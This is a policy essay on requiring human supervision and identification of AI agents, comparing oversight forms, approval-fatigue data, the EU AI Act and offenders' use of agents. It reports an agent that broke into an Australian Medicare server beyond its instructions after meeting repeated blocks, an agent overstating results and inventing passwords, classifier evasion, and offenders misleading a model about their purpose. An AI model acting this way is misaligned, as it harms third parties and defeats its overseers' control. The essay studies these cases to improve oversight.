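A law could require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes, or only to read through the results the next morning. The possible duties differ by a factor of about 20 in how much of a person's time they take. People seem to be bad at approving a long series of commands, but they may be better at judging a plan. Supervision is best suited to agents that exceed their instructions, as an OpenAI agent did when it broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. It is poorly suited to deliberate misuse, because offenders would supervise their own agents.

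### Five forms of supervision

The user, the deploying organisation or the model's provider could supervise an agent. The user knows what the task is for, but may lack the skill or patience to check the agent's work. The deploying organisation, such as the user's employer, can appoint trained staff. The provider can see what goes into and out of the model, but often doesn't know the purpose of the work. An open-weight model may have no provider, which leaves only the user and the organisation to supervise.

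The strictest rule would require the user to approve every action. The agent would stop before each command or file change and show the user its exact text. Anthropic's Claude Code worked roughly this way by default for individual and team subscribers until August 2026. An inspector could check the product's settings and its log of approvals, but could not tell from the log whether anyone had read the text before approving it.

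A lighter duty would require approval only for listed high-risk actions, such as deleting data, spending money or giving someone access to a system. The user or a trained colleague would see only a few requests, ideally with an explanation of what each action would do. Writing the list is difficult because sending code to a repository is routine if the repository is private to the team but a leak if it is public. In practice, a program would have to classify each action as it arose, so an inspector would need to test that program as well as check for the approvals.

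With check-ins, the agent pauses after a set time or number of steps until the user or employer has read a progress report and told it to continue. Compliance is fairly easy to check because software can enforce a numerical limit, as it can with a drone's height. But a user could avoid the pause by splitting a long task into several short ones. The agent is also unsupervised between check-ins, and it may write the progress report itself.

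Live watching with a stop button is the form of supervision closest to the line-of-sight rule for drones. Someone from the deploying organisation, or possibly the provider, follows the agent's actions on a screen and can stop the agent. An inspector could check who was on shift, how many agents each person watched and whether the button worked. The job is harder than a drone observer's, because the person has to work out what a line of code will do to a computer somewhere else, whereas a drone observer can see at once that a helicopter is close.

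The last form is review afterwards, in which the organisation or the provider reads the records of a finished run. This is supervision only if the work has not yet taken effect, as with Holloran's coding agents, whose changes wait for approval. If the work has already taken effect, the review is an investigation. An inspector could re-examine a sample of the runs to see what the reviewers missed.

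### The supervision ratio for a ten-hour task

Suppose an agent works for ten hours and takes 1,000 actions. The table uses invented times to show how the supervision ratio (human hours per hour of agent work) differs between the five forms.

| Form of supervision | Assumed human attention | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 30 seconds for each of 1,000 actions | 8 hours 20 minutes | 0.83 |
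| Approval of high-risk actions | 3 minutes for each of 20 actions | 1 hour | 0.10 |
| Hourly check-ins | 5 minutes after each of the first nine hours | 45 minutes | 0.08 |
| Live watching, one agent per person | The whole run | 10 hours | 1.00 |
| Review afterwards | One reading of the records | 30 minutes | 0.05 |

Live watching takes the most human time but delays the agent least of the four forms that apply during the run. If one person watched ten agents, the ratio would fall to 0.1, the same as for one coordinator overseeing ten drones under Part 108. Each agent would then get six minutes of attention an hour.

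The ratio for approving every action depends heavily on how carefully the user reads. At five seconds per action, the total falls to 83 minutes and the ratio to 0.14. A user who reads this quickly obeys the rule just as a more careful user does, so requiring approval of every action does not guarantee any particular amount of attention.

Waiting for the user's approval can also take much longer than the decision itself. If the agent reaches a high-risk action at 7 p.m. and the user returns at 9 a.m., the work waits 14 hours for a three-minute decision.

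### How well people check an agent's commands

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe and useful.

The same article describes a controlled experiment that is more informative. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the ten-hour example, 950 of the 1,000 requests would come after the first 50.

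The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its own product. Even if real developers were three times as good as the testers, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

"Auto mode" replaced most permission requests with an automated check, called a classifier, that examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed.

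The classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught six of those, about 5%. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A law requiring a person to approve every action would therefore have added very little safety in this test, while taking a lot of people's time.

A classifier can fail too. The AI safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past this one, and it missed 7% of them even after Anthropic strengthened it. For high-stakes changes to working systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

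Human reviewers are somewhat more likely to catch harm that takes several steps. If a reviewer has a 13.6% chance of catching each of five dangerous commands, and the chances are independent, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − 0.864⁵, or about 52%. At the late-session rate of 5%, the probability is about 23%. Both figures are probably too high, because someone who has stopped reading is likely to miss all five.

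Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many users avoid the requests altogether. By the time of the August article, 62% of users had told Claude Code to stop asking about at least some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. Requiring human approval of every action would mean removing these settings, which only the companies that make the products could do reliably.

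Users respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan arrives once, and the user is well placed to judge whether it matches the goal. The 39% suggests that people still exercise judgment when requests are few and concern something they understand. It doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe behavior, because many people may reject a safe plan that they don't like, and the agent could later depart from a plan they approved.

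### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

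Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases users wanted to add technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who notices that an agent is using the wrong file format won't necessarily notice that it is leaking a password.

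Harder tasks also got less supervision. In agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The study treats both figures as upper limits, because its method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Claude Code partly made up for the reduced supervision by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though an agent can only ask about problems it recognises.

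The study concludes that a duty to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It recommends that policymakers focus instead on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in fewer interruptions, but the experiment with paid testers supports its objection to requiring approval for every action. An inspector would find it much harder to assess whether people can monitor and intervene effectively than to check a log of approvals.

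Research on older machines suggests the same. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. They concluded that it affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, so a supervisor with other work to do may be poor at watching an agent live.

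Supervisors may also find agents harder to follow in future. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people catch an agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### The Medicare portal breach

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in *Press conference* (2026) that an OpenAI research team used an internal model to research public spending on medicine on June 18, 2026, and that the model broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to between 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in Australia, which was late morning on June 18 at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

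The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. At the Medicare site, it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

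Nobody had asked the agent to break into the server, so it was exceeding its instructions, not being misused. An OpenAI researcher who had seen the break-in as it happened would have had good reason to end the run.

But nobody at OpenAI documented the breach until a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs, which had recorded it by August 12, nearly eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until September 10, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

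Review afterwards found the breach, but it came too late to prevent it and was expensive. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents.

A human supervisor could not have approved every action at this scale. Spending one second on each of a billion runs would take one person about 139 years, at 2,000 working hours a year. Requiring approval only for a list of high-risk actions might also have failed, because the agent got in through a page that anyone could use. Any sensible list would include creating a file on someone else's server, but the agent had already broken in by the time it did that.

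A check-in triggered by a number of refusals looks more promising. Albanese said that the agent met repeated blocks before it found a way around them, and a program can count these. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, goes back to asking the user for approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A similar count of refusals by outside websites might have brought in a person before the break-in. But websites often turn away automated visitors for ordinary reasons, so the threshold would need testing to avoid too many false alarms.

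OpenAI now uses automated monitoring to flag agent activity that a person should check. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, quote the company's statement that its current systems would have detected the activity and "paged our team for urgent human review". That is OpenAI's own judgment in hindsight, but the arrangement makes sense because it takes very little human time per run and directs that time to the runs most likely to need it.

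The company also cut off live internet access in these research environments and now gives its agents stored copies of web pages. This change would have prevented the breach even without supervision, much as a software block can keep a drone out of an airport. Stored pages are enough for research into published statistics, but not for an agent that has to book a flight or answer an email. Supervision is most valuable in cases like these, where the agent needs a dangerous ability to do its job.

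The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) combined the two approaches after its own agents, during a test of hacking skills, acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, then added tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work.

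### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Under Article 14, developers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 says the design must let those people understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system safely with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In the terms used for agents, this is mostly live watching, although the law doesn't require anyone to watch all the time. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd,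 the law adds a form of approval. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. An amending law postponed the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* gives July 27, 2026 as the day the amendment took effect, less than a week before the first duties would have begun. So there is no enforcement record to show whether Article 14 works.

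Article 14 also applies only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose rather than on whether it runs unsupervised. The high-risk categories include employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The article could therefore cover an agent that screens job applicants for ten minutes, but usually wouldn't cover one that writes software for ten days. The Act probably wouldn't have applied to the Medicare agent even if the agent had been running in Europe, because it generally excludes research and development before a system reaches the market.

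Australia may go further. Its government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, which Prime Minister Albanese said would draw on lessons from the breach. Any of the five forms of supervision could satisfy his principle that "humans must remain in control", so the law's requirements will depend on its details.

The European law is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Developers must enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question how anyone could enforce this. A regulator can check that a warning appears on a screen, but can't easily check whether an employee who has seen it hundreds of times is still sceptical. They also point out that the law puts this duty mainly on developers, although over-reliance depends partly on workplace conditions, such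 as how much time people have for each decision.

### Duties that people cannot carry out

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher, made a broader case against such duties in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require of them, and that the policies legitimise bad systems because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say.

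The experiment with dangerous commands fits the first objection well. The second could apply to agents too. A company whose agent destroyed a customer's records could produce a log showing that the customer had approved the command, after approving 600 others that day. The law would have moved the blame to someone who had little chance of preventing the damage.

Supervising an agent is in one way easier than supervision in Green's examples. An official who sees one defendant's risk score usually cannot tell if it is wrong. A person who sees an agent trying to get around a website's security needs some technical knowledge to recognise the problem, but does not need to compare thousands of cases. However, an agent can take its next step before the person has understood the last one.

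Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective oversight requires an overseer who has the power to change what the system does, access to the relevant information, self-control, and fitting intentions. These conditions help explain why approving plans might work better than approving commands, since a user usually understands a plan. An overseer who is a criminal would not have fitting intentions.

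Catching even one dangerous command in seven has some benefit, so one could also reply to Green that a weak check is better than none. But checking takes hours of attention, and it may lead people to give an agent more access than they otherwise would because they assume someone is checking.

Green proposed instead that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan. For AI agents, a regulator could similarly ask a company to show how often its supervisors catch dangerous actions, not just that it has supervisors.

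That evidence need not be hard to collect. Airports already test baggage screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens, and a company could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in the same way. With 20 planted commands, a supervisor who catches half would stop about ten on average, and one who performs like the paid testers would stop about three. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a trade-off for regulators between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and tests like these, which take more resources and must suit each setting.

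Companies could also meet a required catch rate with people, classifiers or both. By Anthropic's figures, a company required to stop 80% of clearly dangerous commands could do so with the classifier alone, but not by relying only on users like the testers.

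## Would a supervision requirement stop people who misuse agents?

In deliberate misuse, the person supervising the agent is usually the offender. Planting fake dangerous commands can show whether a supervisor catches an agent's mistakes, but it does not help when the supervisor wants the agent to do harm. In the best-documented cases, offenders already supervised their agents to some extent because they wanted the work done properly. A strict duty to supervise could limit how many attacks one person runs at once, but only if offenders obeyed it or a provider enforced it. Where a provider exists, monitoring by the provider is more promising because it does not need the offender's consent.

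### When the supervisor is the offender

Supervision works better against mistakes than against misuse, because an offender does not want to stop an agent that is doing the harm they intend. Supervision could even increase the harm, since the offender can correct the agent's errors. Similarly, a smuggler who keeps a drone in sight can land a package more accurately in a prison yard.

In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended active human oversight to protect against agents that do things nobody intended or approved (MLex, 2026). In November, when it warned about people who use agents to attack others, it instead advised potential victims to improve their basic security, which would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

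The objection fails if the supervisor and the offender are different people. A bank employee might use the bank's agent to copy customer records and sell them. If a colleague had to approve any export of customer data, the employee would need to deceive the colleague or bring them into the crime. A law could require this kind of separation within organisations, and it would probably deter some insiders. It would not stop an offender who works alone with a personal account.

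### An espionage campaign with human approval

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The agent did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

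People chose the targets and made the main decisions. For example, the agent stopped for their approval before it moved from studying a target to attacking it, and before it took data away. Anthropic estimates that each campaign needed human intervention at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points".

These approvals took very little time. In one typical stage, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, the agent worked for two to six hours and the person spent five to 20 minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, the supervision ratio is about 0.04 for the first stage and 0.05 for the second. Hourly check-ins on a ten-hour task would require a ratio of about 0.08, based on the times assumed earlier.

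The operators needed to supervise the agent for much the same reason a lawful business does. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work.

A law requiring human approval of high-risk actions would have changed almost nothing here, because the group was already approving the actions that any sensible law would classify as high-risk. Hourly check-ins would have interrupted a four-hour stretch three times and added about 15 minutes of work, a trivial burden for a state-sponsored group.

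Approving every action would have been a burden, because at its peak the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second. Reviewing 3,000 requests at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours, but clicking "approve" every five seconds would take only about four. An offender also has even less reason than an honest user to read each request carefully.

### One extortionist and 17 organisations

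In a case from a few months earlier, a single criminal used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Ransom demands generally ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and some were higher.

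The agent did much of the technical work and helped decide which data to take and how much money to ask for. But when Anthropic compared the two cases in November, it described people in this earlier one as "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". A duty to watch the agent would therefore have required little that the criminal was not already doing.

The criminal seems to have rejected one form of supervision. In a simulated session summary that Anthropic published, the user had "disabled confirmations", meaning the agent's requests for approval. Anthropic wrote the summary as an illustration, so it is weak evidence about the details. Still, one would expect this behavior, because a supervision feature that users can switch off will not restrain those who find it inconvenient.

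Switching it off would not have made the criminal conspicuous either, because many honest users do the same.

### Cases from 2026

More recent offenders have given their agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In some, a person chose each target. In others, groups of agents worked on several victims at once, for hours or days, with minimal supervision. One espionage group had 13 agents collecting public information on a schedule with nobody involved.

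A supervision rule would require something new from offenders like these, which is the best evidence that it could matter. But the same report gives two reasons for doubt. First, offenders kept the decisions they cared about most, including choosing targets and reviewing results. Second, a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so those offenders could have complied with almost any supervision rule and done the same damage.

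These cases show that people can do serious harm with agents they supervise. Anthropic says it chose the cases because they were notable and novel, so they do not indicate what share of offenders leave their agents unsupervised.

### How many attacks one person could run

A supervision requirement is more likely to limit the number of attacks than to prevent any particular one, because an offender can't use the time they must spend watching one agent to start another.

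The size of this effect depends on how much human work each attack needs anyway. Let H be the hours an offender works in a week, T the length of an operation, r the supervision ratio that the law requires, and s the hours of human work that each operation needs regardless of the law, such as choosing a victim and negotiating a payment. The number of operations per week is then

N = H / (s + rT).

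The table assumes a 50-hour working week and operations that last ten hours each. One column is for crimes that need half an hour of human work each, and the other is for crimes that need ten hours.

| Duty on the offender | Supervision per operation | Operations a week if s is 30 minutes | Operations a week if s is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 5 |
| Hourly check-ins | 45 minutes | 40 | 4.7 |
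| Continuous watching, ten agents at once | 1 hour | 33 | 4.5 |
| Continuous watching, one agent at a time | 10 hours | 4.8 | 2.5 |

Requiring people to watch one agent at a time, continuously, would cut the highly automated crimes by about 95%. This is the agent equivalent of the drone rule that forbids a pilot to fly or observe more than one aircraft at once. Requiring only check-ins would cut those crimes by 60%. Crimes that already take ten hours of a person's time would fall less, by half with continuous watching and by 7% with check-ins.

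The extortion campaign was closer to the second kind. It attacked seventeen organisations in a month, or about four a week. One person watching a single agent continuously could attack more than that if each operation took ten hours and little other work. Anthropic does not give the actual hours, but if they were similar, even the strictest duty in the table might have allowed the whole campaign.

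An offender could also recruit people to watch the agents. Running 100 ten-hour operations a week with one watcher per agent would take 1,000 hours, or 20 people working 50 hours each. The watchers would need no skill if the rule required only that a human be present. A state intelligence service could hire 20 people easily, but a lone criminal would find it expensive and risky, since any of them might talk to the police.

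The scale argument is therefore strongest when applied to small-time criminals who want to attack many victims cheaply. It is weak when applied to spies and to criminals who pick a few valuable targets.

### When the extra labour would matter

Agents are already cheap enough to run that labour can be a large part of the total cost. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on a simulated company network, the hardest that AISI had built. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. Constantin (2026) reports 12 runs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

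Real attacks would probably cost more, because AISI switched off the model's safeguards against harmful hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. Even so, the figure is enough for a rough estimate of what a supervision duty would add.

For an offender who values an hour of time at $50, watching a five-hour run would add $250, raising the total cost from $168 to $418. Hourly check-ins of five minutes would add only about $17. Under the earlier condition, a calculating offender's gain G must exceed c + pF. Continuous watching multiplies c by about 2.5, while check-ins hardly change it.

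Whether this deters anyone depends on the expected gain. Without supervision, a criminal who demands $75,000, the low end of the extortion case, would break even if about one attack in 450 led to payment, compared with about one in 180 under continuous supervision. The requirement would change the decision only for attacks with a success rate between those two figures. At a success rate of one in 50, the attacks would be very profitable either way.

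To break even on $2,000 payments from small shops, a criminal would need one in 12 attacks to succeed without the duty and one in five with it. An attack on a shop is more likely to fall between these rates than one on a large company, because small payments are worthwhile only at a much higher success rate. Anthropic argues that autonomous agents make "previously marginal targets viable" by lowering the cost of each attack. The duty would partly reverse that change by requiring labour, so small organisations would probably benefit most.

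If the price of running agents keeps falling, supervisors' labour will make up a larger share of the total cost. At $10 a run, continuous supervision would multiply the cost by 26. A supervision requirement would then be a more effective limit on offenders who obeyed it, but also a heavier burden on everyone else.

### Making offenders obey

All these figures hold only if the offender complies. A person willing to commit extortion will not voluntarily keep a record of hourly check-ins, so a provider would have to build the limit into its service, for example by pausing any agent after an hour until a person responds.

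An offender might have a program respond instead. The provider could ask for something harder to automate, such as a video check of the user's identity. Anthropic describes a criminal group that had already automated its way past identity checks at other online services, so a video check would make cheating harder but not impossible. An offender could also spread the work over several accounts. The provider can enforce a limit of one agent per person only if it knows which accounts belong to the same person.

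Enforcement could also make some offenders harder to notice by slowing them down. The NCSC says that current attacks by agents are "noisy", in Martin's word, which makes them easy to detect. An agent that paused every hour and attacked one victim at a time would be less noisy, although it would also do less damage per week.

### Models without a provider

An offender who runs an open-weight model on private hardware can ignore any limit that a provider enforces. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that monitoring, automated filters and account bans all require control over access to the model. Once a developer has published the parameters, nobody has that control. Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

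Open-weight models are weaker than the best ones available from providers, but the gap is small. AISI tested two leading open-weight models in mid-2026 and found that their hacking skills matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Lawfare similarly describes open-weight models as "extremely useful" for coordinating attacks, even though one of them was worse than its closed rivals at finding new weaknesses.

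If the gap is four to seven months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, between March and June 2027. It could take longer, because AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the largest recent jumps in ability. Still, if a law took two years to pass and enforce, people could probably already avoid it by using open-weight models as capable as today's best agents.

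Escaping a supervision requirement might even save an offender money. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models did not get as far through the attack as the best closed ones, but they may be good enough for attacks on poorly protected organisations.

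Open-weight models also weaken the argument from scale. The offenders most likely to attack hundreds of victims have the most to gain from avoiding a limit on numbers, and the work of setting up their own model is spread over all those attacks. A supervision requirement would in practice apply mainly to offenders who attack too rarely to bother setting up a model, and a limit on numbers would hardly affect them.

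Lawmakers might extend the duty to companies that rent out computing power, since many users of open-weight models run them on rented machines. These companies know less than a provider does about what their customers are doing. Customers could also move to a company in another country or buy their own equipment.

### Access under someone else's name

Offenders can also use a provider's best models through somebody else's account. The NCSC attributes the rise in attacks since September 2026 partly to ready-made hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other companies' software use a model, and an API key is the secret code that identifies the paying customer. The resellers sell discounted access to models, and criminals increasingly supply the resellers with stolen keys.

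Anthropic reports several attacks of this kind. One French-speaking activist relied entirely on stolen keys for a month-long campaign against 42 European political parties and related organisations, and got inside at least 14. A member of an extortion group used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. All the keys came from Anthropic's customers, and the company says these offenders never broke into its own systems.

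When someone misuses an agent with a stolen API key, the provider's records connect the activity to the customer whose key was stolen. If the law held account holders responsible for supervising their agents, that customer would be the first person to face questions.

A check-in could help, though, if the provider sent the request to the account's registered owner, by phone for example, rather than to whoever was using the key. A thief could not answer it, so a stolen key might stop working after an hour instead of a month. Banks confirm unusual card payments the same way. This avoids the main objection to supervision, because the person answering is no longer the offender.

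This method would still have weaknesses. Companies use API keys in software that runs overnight with nobody available to answer, so providers could probably require confirmation only for unusual activity. Honest owners might also approve the thief's request out of habit. The method would not stop offenders who had opened their own accounts.

Offenders who buy resold access may also get a worse model or become victims themselves. Anthropic found one group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their passwords. These risks raise c a little, but evidently not enough to deter many offenders.

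### Monitoring by the provider

A provider can detect misuse without the offender's agreement. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, run automated checks on the model's inputs and outputs, assign investigators to suspicious accounts, and ban the people responsible. The success of these measures depends on how well the provider carries them out, but they do not rely on the offender's conduct as a supervision requirement does.

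Providers have found many offenders. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators identified them. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out less by technical skill than by how they organise their agents. This suggests that running many agents at once is a useful warning sign, even if a law against it would be hard to enforce. Honest heavy users also run many agents, so a provider would need other evidence before banning anyone.

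The number of bans is a poor measure of how much harm they prevented, because a banned offender may open another account, buy stolen access or switch to an open-weight model. The number of offenders whom Anthropic missed is also unknown.

Some misuse was detected early and some late. The espionage group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims, but some break-ins had already succeeded. The extortionist had already reached as many as 17 organisations. By contrast, Anthropic says it stopped a commercial propaganda operation before the operation had built a real audience, though the operators had already published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. In another propaganda case, the first clue was a tip from outside investigators.

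The group in the espionage case was hard to detect because it had given Claude a false account of its purpose, and each task looked legitimate on its own. A provider therefore has to examine an account's activity as a whole. OpenAI now monitors more of the context when an account seems high-risk, and makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from that account.

Refusals have also become more reliable. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its safeguards against hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold. A determined offender can keep trying, but each refused request gives the provider another reason to look at the account.

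Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic published in September involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. The company says the extra safeguards on these models greatly reduce their ability to help with harmful hacking. Those safeguards may explain the result, but the models may also have had fewer users, or the people misusing them may have been better at hiding it.

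Speed now matters more than it did. Some of the break-ins in Anthropic's 2026 report took only two or three hours. If an offender runs 100 operations a week, as in the first column of the table, and the provider takes two weeks to ban the account, the offender completes 200. The two kinds of control would reduce that number as follows:

- Hourly check-ins, fully obeyed, would reduce it to 80.
- Continuous watching of one agent at a time, fully obeyed, would reduce it to about ten.
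- Detection within one day, with no supervision duty at all, would reduce it to about 14.

Faster detection would therefore limit misuse nearly as much as the strictest form of supervision, and it would not rely on criminals following the rules. If a provider could enforce both, the effects would multiply. An offender who had to pause every hour and was banned after a day would complete about six operations.

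Provider monitoring also has drawbacks. Companies that test their clients' security with permission do much the same things as criminals, so automated checks will sometimes block them. Monitoring also requires the provider to examine what its customers do, including customers with confidential work. Neither monitoring nor a supervision requirement covers agents outside the provider's control.

### What nobody has measured

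Nearly all the detailed evidence about how offenders work comes from companies describing misuse of their own products. These companies can describe only the cases they detected, and they have an interest in appearing vigilant. Offenders who work slowly, supervise their agents closely and attack few victims may be the least likely to appear in these accounts, which would make misuse look more automated than it is.

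No one has directly tested a supervision requirement either. The European Union's oversight duties do not yet apply, and they would not cover most of these agents. A provider could test such a requirement by imposing check-ins on long runs for a random half of new accounts, then comparing how many accounts in each half it later banned for misuse. Offenders who moved to another provider would make the check-ins look more effective than they were, so several providers would have to share their results.

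An easier first step would be to use records that providers already have. Anthropic could publish how many hours of agent work each of the 832 banned accounts ran in a typical week, and how often a person stepped in. If most accounts ran less than 40 hours a week, one person could have watched all of an account's work, so a supervision requirement would not have limited them. If a few accounts ran thousands of hours a week and caused most of the harm, the case for limiting scale would be much stronger. The most useful figure would be the time between an account's first harmful act and its ban, since that determines how much an offender can do before anyone intervenes.

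## Could AI agents be required to identify themselves?

AI agents could technically identify themselves, at least when they use the web. A website can check a digital signature on an agent's request almost instantly. But the signature usually identifies the company that runs the agent rather than the person using it, and an offender who controls the computer sending the requests can omit the signature. Like Remote ID, an identification requirement would probably work better on careless users and on agents that exceed their instructions than on people who mean harm.

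### What a credential could contain

A credential could show that the sender is an agent, which system it runs on, who is responsible for it, and what it is allowed to do.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that a regulator could require agents to identify themselves as non-human when they deal with people. It also proposes attaching an "agent card" with further details to the identifier.

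The system is harder to identify. A credential could include a hash, a short code computed from the model's parameters. But as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out, two agents from the same release share the same hash, so it identifies the release and not the individual agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance, such as a single chat session, its own ID. Websites can't rely on behaviour to tell agents apart either, because the same prompt can lead to different actions each time, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology.

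A website also has to trust the sender's claim about which model is running. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that ordinary logins based on secret keys prove neither who is operating an agent nor what code it runs. The paper describes a prototype that checks the user's biometrics and produces a mathematical proof of which program ran, though even a perfect proof would not show what the user meant to do with the program.

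The credential can link an agent to whoever is responsible for it without displaying a name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses binding an agent to a person or company whose identity stays private. A website might receive only a number, while the provider keeps the matching name.

### One signed request

The IETF, the internet standards body, has a working group on signatures for automated web traffic. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the group's current proposal.

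1. Before any request, the agent's provider creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.

2. The agent prepares a request for the shop's page. It adds the address of the public key, a code that picks out the right key, and the times when the signature begins and expires. In their August version, Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of 24 hours at most.

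3. The provider's software uses the private key to compute a signature over these details and the shop's domain name.

4. The shop fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the signed details.

5. The shop treats the request as verified, invalid or unverified, which means that it could not get the key. It then decides whether to send the page.

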